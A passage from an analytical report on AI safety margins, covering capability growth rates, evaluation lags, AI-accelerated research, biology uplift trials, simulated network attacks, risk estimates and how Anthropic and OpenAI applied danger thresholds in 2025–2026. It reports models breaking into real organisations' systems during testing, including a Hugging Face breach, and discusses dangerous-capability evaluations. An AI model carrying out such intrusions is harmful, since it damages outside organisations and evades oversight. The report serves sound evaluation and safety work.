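| METR's seven-month trend, over nine months | 2.4 times | 6 times | 1.3 too low |
| The fast case for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours, later 3.6 | 1.8 too high, later 1.2 |
| Path to Cotra's median, at Opus 4.6 | 6.7 hours | 12 hours | 0.8 too low |

At the four-month doubling rate, a six-month buffer is 1.5 doublings, so these errors range from about half the buffer to slightly more than all of it. Three cases are too few to show how often a given error occurs, and forecasters may be more likely to write about their surprises. Cotra's error may be smaller than it looks, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours. Her median can't be checked on the same tasks, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

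A developer should not treat the growth rate as known. Actual growth exceeded METR's trend by about 0.9 doublings every six months. Adding that error to the 1.5 doublings of expected growth gives a buffer of 2.4 doublings, or a factor of about 5, before any allowance for hidden capability or a misplaced threshold. Only forecasts that are too low use up the safety margin, although forecasts that are too high waste the developer's time and money.

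An average rate also leaves out sudden jumps. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each twice as capable as the last. A six-month interval contains either one release or two, so capability grows twofold or fourfold, not 2.8-fold as the formula gives. The company can allow for this by rounding up to a whole number of releases. It is harder to plan for a release that improves much more than usual, as the two models in AISI's hacking tests did. There have been too few such releases to estimate how often they happen.

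Some apparent jumps may be measurement errors. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a time horizon 2.4 times as long, while even doubling every 89 days would give only a 1.8-fold increase. But excluding METR's public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about seven hours, which removes most of the jump.

### How long the interval really is

Anthropic's reports may describe its models as they were 30 days before publication, and METR says that one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. If reports are six months apart, a 30-day lag and a two-week evaluation could make an assessment about seven and a half months old before the next one is published.

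| Interval | Doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 7.5 months | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

If the developer then needs two months to build safeguards, the interval grows to nine and a half months. At the four-month rate, capability grows by a factor of 5.2 in that period, nearly twice the growth in the nominal six months.

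Outside testers may have to wait even longer. After METR added Mythos Preview to its list of time horizons in May 2026, the list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

Companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic's internal test scores included three unreleased models that were better than any public one. If a developer assesses models only before release, its staff may use a new model for months without a current assessment. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm through its work inside the company. To address these dangers, developers have to assess a model before they use it internally.

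Testing during training shortens the interval between assessments. If capability doubles every four months, the safety margin for monthly checks has to include a factor of only 1.2 for growth. However, frequent checks are likely to be less thorough. If a quick test underestimates capability by half a doubling, that error is larger than the quarter of a doubling that the model gains in a month.

Upgrades can make a model more capable after its assessment. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that retested only when a model's name changed would have missed this improvement.

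### When AI speeds up AI research

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether the growth rate is rising. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November.

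Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were growing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate was higher than an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 times, partly because METR included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate had otherwise not changed.

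A change in the rate multiplies the exponent in the growth formula:

growth factor = 2^(speed-up × interval / doubling time)

Greenblatt put the doubling time of horizons at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, before the acceleration. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in six months. If their growth sped up as much as Anthropic's index did, the factor would be 5.9. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, it would be between 3.4 and 17. These figures are only an illustration, because Anthropic's index and METR's horizons measure different things, but they show that a moderate error in estimating the speed-up becomes a large error in the buffer.

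METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that part of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Readers can't settle the question from METR's public report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

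The cause of the faster growth matters more for the next safety margin than for the present one. Growth that depends on spending can slow when the money runs out. If AI is speeding up its own development, each better model may help produce its successor sooner, and the doubling time could keep shrinking. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

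The index may exaggerate the acceleration because its tasks are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Forecasters, however, had underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A developer can respond to faster growth by testing more often, even without knowing its cause. At 1.9 times the old speed, capability grows as much in 3.2 months as it used to in six, so a buffer designed for six months would last about half as long. To keep the same protection, the developer would have to test roughly every three months and have safeguards ready correspondingly sooner.

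## Attempts to find the level at which models become dangerous

Researchers can test a model to estimate what it can do now, some of what the tests missed and how fast its successors will improve. The danger threshold, *T*, also depends on what attackers can do with the model's help and how well their targets defend themselves. Researchers have tried to find this threshold using trials with human participants, simulated attacks and experts' estimates of harm. Real break-ins by models have also provided unplanned evidence.

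### A trial in a biology laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

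The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Two more successes among the people with models would have given them the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group would succeed. At the lower actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12 percent with models. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the trial would still have missed the effect roughly one time in four.

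Pooling all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task for people with models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

The upper end of that interval is the most useful figure for a safety margin. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 multiplied a novice's chances on a typical task by at most about 2.6. But the trial can't show how much uplift would be dangerous, because that depends on how many steps an attack has and how many of them a model makes easier. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50 percent chance each give less than a 1 percent chance of overall success. If a model raised one of those steps to 70 percent, the overall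 chance would still be about 1 percent, but if it raised all seven, the chance would be about 8 percent, more than ten times the original. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, as the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together was only 1.3.

### Why the result bounds the threshold only loosely

The models in the trial are now old. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. If skill in biology had doubled every four months, as AISI's fit suggests for software tasks, the models of November 2026 would be nearly four doublings ahead of those of August 2025. Skill in biology may have improved more slowly, but a null result from 2025 can't establish whether current models are dangerous.

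Some of the failures also came from bad advice that newer models might not give. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compared the participants' conversations with their laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 people with models requested materials, but only 29 tried a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right fragments, which suggested that most of those who failed lacked manual skill, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

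If better advice had brought all 60 people to that stage and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that led to these failures.

The trial measured both the model and people's ability to use it. Models alone can do much better than people using them, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with models 28 percent, and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. The same model could become more dangerous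 as people learn to use models better.

Other limits of the trial make an attack look easier than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire the materials themselves and never carried out the tasks as one continuous process. Olvera adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that the trial did not cover deployment. So even a high success rate would have left much of the path to a weapon untested. The trial also can't show how capable a model must be to become dangerous when experts use it, since they can recognise wrong answers and may benefit more from the model's help.

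The trial's lasting contribution is probably its baseline for what novices can do without AI, which people had disagreed about widely. METR argues that this baseline would help researchers interpret an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial. It proposes running a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for models released in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, though METR expects later ones to be faster. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if the results are worrying, which it can't do for a model whose weights it has already published.

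### Trials with newer models

Newer trials have mostly tested planning rather than laboratory work, and models seem to help more with planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That is well above the 1.4-fold uplift in the laboratory.

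*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a larger planning trial by Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned with a model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third began without a model and then used one to revise its plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, using criteria they had set in advance.

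But the graders sometimes rated plans written with the model's help as equal to an expert's instructions. The same model could therefore count as dangerous under a policy that sets its threshold at expert-level instructions and safe under one based on uplift.

In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial testing whether the company's new model helped novices with a biological plan more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. Reflection concluded that neither offered material uplift, but the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps relative to having no model. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

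Anthropic has set a threshold of twofold uplift for its trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, and says Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the true uplift for Opus 4.5 may not be below 2. The scores also measure the quality of written protocols, and a protocol that is twice as good doesn't necessarily make an attack twice as likely.

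### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyberattacks are easier to study because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated target. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens. The table shows the results Anterola and colleagues collected for later models with 100 million tokens, and exact 95 percent intervals calculated from the number of attempts.

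| Model | Release | Average steps | Full completions | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

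An early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the later version completed it in six. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of the older models below 5 percent, but ten failures aren't enough to establish that. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine.

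Anterola and colleagues propose that any model able to complete the attack with 100 million tokens should trigger stronger safeguards. To prevent one lucky run from triggering them, they require the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. A stricter rule would need a minimum success rate, such as 5 percent, which they avoided setting because any particular figure is harder to defend than zero.

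Outsiders could easily check this tripwire, as long as the rule fixes the token budget and the supporting software. But the tripwire is based on the point at which models began to finish this simulation, and nobody has shown that real attacks become dangerous at the same point.

The simulation has no active defenders, and it gives every model the same way into the network. In a real company, staff or monitoring software may notice the attacker and cut off its access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders have a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. An attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time in the simulation would then succeed about 12 percent of the time:

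0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

With a 10 percent chance at each step, the success rate would be about 2 percent. But attackers can choose among many targets, and one who tried 100 such companies would succeed about twice on average. A simulation can therefore exaggerate the risk to one well-defended company and still reveal a serious risk to companies in general.

### Break-ins outside the simulation

In 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations while being tested. After one of these breaches, at Hugging Face, OpenAI began to revise its framework. One successful break-in proves that a model has the ability, whereas a model that fails ten times might still succeed on the eleventh attempt. These models had therefore reached or passed the danger threshold for unauthorised entry into a working organisation's systems, and no safety margin remains for that harm.

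This upper bound applies only to that harm. Entering one organisation's systems is much easier than shutting down hospitals or power grids on the scale described in OpenAI's definition, and the organisations involved may have had weaker defences than a power company. Testers also tend to use versions that rarely refuse, so the same models might have done less for a customer.

Such incidents would be more useful if investigators recorded which defences the models met and which of those defences worked. Researchers could then, in a few cases, compare the models' scores on simulated attacks with what happened in the incidents.

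### From a test score to estimated damage

Risk models try to calculate the harm that a given test score implies. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, worked out part of one such calculation. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The expected damage is

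groups × attempts × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × damage per attack

where *p*₁ is the chance that the emails work, *p*₂ the chance that the malware works once the group is in, and *p*₃ the chance that the group then achieves its goal.

The study estimated only *p*₂, which professional forecasters had put at 25 percent without AI. Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench exercises that the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated *p*₂ assuming it was the hardest one the model could solve. The estimates rose to 30–35 percent for the models of the time and to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench.

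If the other factors stay the same, the damage rises in proportion to *p*₂. Suppose such attacks cause $100 million in damage a year without AI (an invented figure). The models of early 2025 would raise that to $120–140 million, and a model that had mastered Cybench would raise it to $160–260 million. But the other factors would probably change too. For example, a model that let each group make ten times as many attempts would multiply the damage by ten even if *p*₂ did not change.

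The experts worked in two groups. For an exercise that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, the final estimates were between 35 and 45 percent in one group and 27 or 28 percent in the other. The first group's average uplift over the 25 percent baseline was about six times the second's. The first group thought many criminals lacked technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought isolated puzzles revealed little about real attacks, which are messier. Better measurements of the model would not resolve this disagreement, because both groups saw the same score.

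Longer exercises did not always worry the experts more. Two members of the first group gave a lower estimate for a two-hour exercise than for the 42-minute one, and one explained that the longer one was more tedious and required less creativity. Ranking capabilities by task length can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by danger.

Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from SaferAI, which also ran the pilot study, sets out a fuller version of the approach. Experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter at five levels of capability, then discuss and revise their answers. The method shows where experts disagree, but the results still depend on their judgement.

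The biology trial is a rare test of such judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 forecasters with strong records. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The second prediction was about five times too high. That error would have made a developer more cautious, but experts could just as easily underestimate another danger.

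Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm in dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then set their own values for how much a model at the level of Mythos Preview would increase the number of attacks and their success rate. They calculate that if anyone could use such a model through a public service, the extra harm would be about $68 billion a year, or nearly $14 billion even with the lowest estimate of the cost of cybercrime.

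They compare these totals with the $1 billion that California law uses to define a catastrophic risk. But that threshold applies to damage from a single incident, and 73 percent of their total comes from common crimes such as phishing, most of which cause small losses. The calculation suggests that wide access to such a model could be very costly, but it doesn't show how capable a model must be for a single attack to become a catastrophe.

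For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure. Companies report enough break-ins for researchers to check some assumptions about cyberattacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history. Experts can estimate an attacker's chance of success at each stage, but they have few past attacks to check those estimates against. Multiplying the estimates can also understate the risk, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through is 19 percent.

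### How far the companies' thresholds differ

Developers have dealt with this uncertainty differently. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared define capability thresholds. The table summarises the wording that Anterola and colleagues found in the three main companies' policies.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | "High": removes obstacles to large-scale attacks; "Critical": attacks well-protected systems by itself |
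| Biology, lower level | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Uplift for people with low to medium resources | Meaningful help for novices with known threats |
| Biology, upper level | Significant help towards damage far beyond past catastrophes | None | Helps experts create new threats, or completes the laboratory work by itself |
| AI research | Two years of progress in one | Substantially faster progress | Five times the usual pace for several months |

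The difference is largest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's earlier policy left open whether cyberattack capabilities needed a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. As a result, Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview in April 2026, while OpenAI had one for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack three times as often as GPT-5.5.

The lower biological thresholds are worded much more alike, but companies could still make different decisions under them. Anthropic wrote in April that "many models already" gave significant help under a literal reading of its own upper threshold, and that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Outsiders can't tell from a threshold's wording whether a model has crossed it if the company that wrote it can't.

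Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are similar in that both require 12 months more progress than usual. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year, and OpenAI's is five times the usual pace for three months, which produces 15 months of progress. But OpenAI's requires a much sharper acceleration, so a model could meet Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's.

Disagreement about how much harm counts as a catastrophe adds to these differences. California's law sets the minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gupta and colleagues used attacks with at least 100 casualties. The danger threshold would differ under these three definitions even if we knew exactly what each model could do.

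### Why the threshold moves

The danger threshold can also change while the model stays the same. Write *D* for the amount by which it falls before the next assessment. The condition for staying on the safe side becomes

*M* + *H* + *G* + *E* < *T* − *D*

In the worked example at the start, a margin of half a doubling remained for error. If the threshold fell by that much, no margin would remain, even if the developer had estimated everything else correctly.

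Better tools can lower the threshold. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can increasingly run specialist biological design software by themselves, which lets more people use it. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to have a similar effect by letting models direct some work that now requires manual skill.

Defences can raise the threshold, in which case *D* is negative. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, are meant to make one route to a biological weapon harder. AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. If it prevented half of the extra harm from common cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues' total would fall from about $68 billion to $43 billion. A developer can't count on such gains, because they depend on how quickly thousands of other organisations adopt the defences.

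A declared threshold can also drift if a developer compares each new model only with earlier ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Comparing against people who have no AI, as in the biology trial, would avoid this, although such people may become harder to find.

Safeguards and access affect how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company policies commonly require an assessment of a model's capabilities before safeguards are added and of the remaining risk afterwards. Anterola and colleagues represent access by multiplying the expected harm by a factor, which is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for approved users and possibly more than 1 for published weights. To bring their estimate below $1 billion, a company would have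 to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

A developer that relies on restricted access also has to plan for those restrictions failing. If someone stole the weights of a model whose restrictions had kept the expected harm at $1 billion, that harm could rise about 68-fold on the same figures. It could perhaps rise further, because the thief could remove the remaining safeguards. The developer therefore needs one threshold estimate for the intended release and a lower one for a stolen copy.

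## Decisions made near the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Developers have to choose safeguards for each new model without knowing where the danger thresholds are. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly released models under stronger safeguards because they could not show that the models were below a declared threshold. They described their uncertainty in words rather than numbers, but their reports contain enough dates and scores to reconstruct part of the margin in several cases.

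### Two early decisions about biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard, without having decided whether the model was capable enough to require them. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It was still testing the model and said it might return to level 2 if the results allowed.

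Most of the evidence compared Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Such a comparison shows that a model is closer to the threshold than an earlier one, but not how far away it still is.

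Anthropic judged Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but that margin lasted only about three months. If skill in weapons work had doubled every 135 days, roughly the rate for software tasks at the time, it would have grown about 1.6-fold in that time. In the small uplift trials that Anterola and colleagues collected, Opus 4 scored 9 percent below Anthropic's threshold of twofold uplift, too close to tell which side of it the model was on.

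Anthropic used the three months to prepare level 3 safeguards. It had noticed some improvement in Sonnet 3.7 and decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic says this let it develop and test them before it needed them. It also found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

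OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could use websites and connect to a user's other applications. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the product as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. In August, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.

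More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still described the High rating in biology as precautionary and said laboratory trials might change it. The rating was based mainly on four written tests of laboratory skills. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
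| Published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that its safety training doesn't make a model look less capable than it is. This decides the result of the third test, in which Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, 10 short of the threshold, and refused or avoided another 16. OpenAI suspects that the third and fourth tests can measure little further improvement.

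It is hard to calculate how far a model is from the danger threshold, although its distance from an expert is easy to calculate because the thresholds are all based on how well experts do. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices gained no detectable benefit from models, even though similar models can outscore most virologists on written tests.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose much faster. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025, but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. Less than three months later, it rated a model High.

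| Date | Model | Cyber rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Solved 9 of 15 simulated network attacks in a later comparison |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Solved 12 of the 15 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High | Produced no complete attack on a real-world target |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Found flaws and parts of attacks in two browsers |
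| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary internal tests and expert opinion |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system |

To decide on the High rating, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

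OpenAI calls these pass marks "canary thresholds". They work as triggers because a model has to reach them before it can reach the declared threshold, but nobody knows how far below the declared threshold they are.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It succeeded 87 percent of the time on the test OpenAI uses to measure this, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the newer model had about three more successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

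The simulated network attacks are better evidence of a real advance, since GPT-5.2-Codex had solved only 8 of the 15. But those networks had no defenders, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular. The model may well have been below the High threshold when OpenAI rated it High.

The next two models could do parts of an attack on well-protected software but could not complete one. According to the security company MindFort, GPT-5.5 struggled to judge which leads to pursue further and to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a whole attack by itself.

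OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

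Even this rating required some judgement. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by producing working attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI describes two such successes in detail. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ partly because OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

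### How much warning the ratings gave

OpenAI announced the two ratings 208 days apart, just under seven months. If hacking skill doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would have grown by a factor of 2.7 in that time, less than half of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. The distance between High and Critical could be smaller than that, since GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below High and Astra above Critical, or larger, since the best models improved faster than AISI's trend.

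Seven months is also close to the longest gap the EU Code normally allows between report updates for the most capable models. A developer on that schedule could have described its best model as High in one report and Critical in the next.

In June, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gave the first public warning that a model might be Critical. The company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

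Both August statements were about Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September. Unless Astra improved a lot during those weeks, it had already reached the declared threshold when OpenAI raised the alarm, so no margin in capability remained. OpenAI still had time to strengthen safeguards before release. But its framework also requires stronger safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, and the alarm probably came too late for that.

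The earlier High rating led OpenAI to strengthen its cyber safeguards, which the company says it did with each release after February. But its own tests did not always have the same safeguards as its products. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the breach. A model rated High therefore helped cause harm in a setting where those safeguards did not protect outsiders.

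Forecasts of competitors' progress gave little extra warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Anyone who planned their defences around even the 6-month estimate would have had far too little time.

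### How much of "not reached" is measurement

OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process by itself. OpenAI tested for these abilities with four prediction tasks, which use harmless or indirect substitutes for weapons work. The table gives the better of the two results where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra that rarely refuses requests.

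| Prediction task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus package | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | Not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Unlike the measured scores, the thresholds depend on expert judgement. OpenAI chose the thresholds for the last three tasks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult. It expects to change the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

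A reader also can't convert the gaps into doublings. In the second task, Astra would need two more improvements like the last one to reach the threshold, while in the first it made no progress. The score in the fourth task is logarithmic, so Astra's score, about a third higher than the threshold, may seem closer than it is. If the score is an average of natural logarithms, Astra gave the mutations that actually occurred a probability about 24 times lower than a model at the threshold would have.

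One test that OpenAI has now retired shows that a low score can be weak evidence of low capability. The company had used it to help decide whether models were below Critical. The model received five proteins and had to find the only one that would bind to a target. The threshold was 30 percent. Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, although guessing one protein at random would score about 20 percent. OpenAI also found that some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting that only one answer was correct.

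Anthropic does not apply its upper biological threshold literally, so whether a model is below it depends on the company's judgement about what the wording means, as well as on the model's scores.

OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI research. Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems from the company's own research, which OpenAI says is below its threshold. The margin on this test is therefore at most nine problems.

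Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of that threshold, called AI R&D-4, but warned that this was difficult to rule out confidently. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

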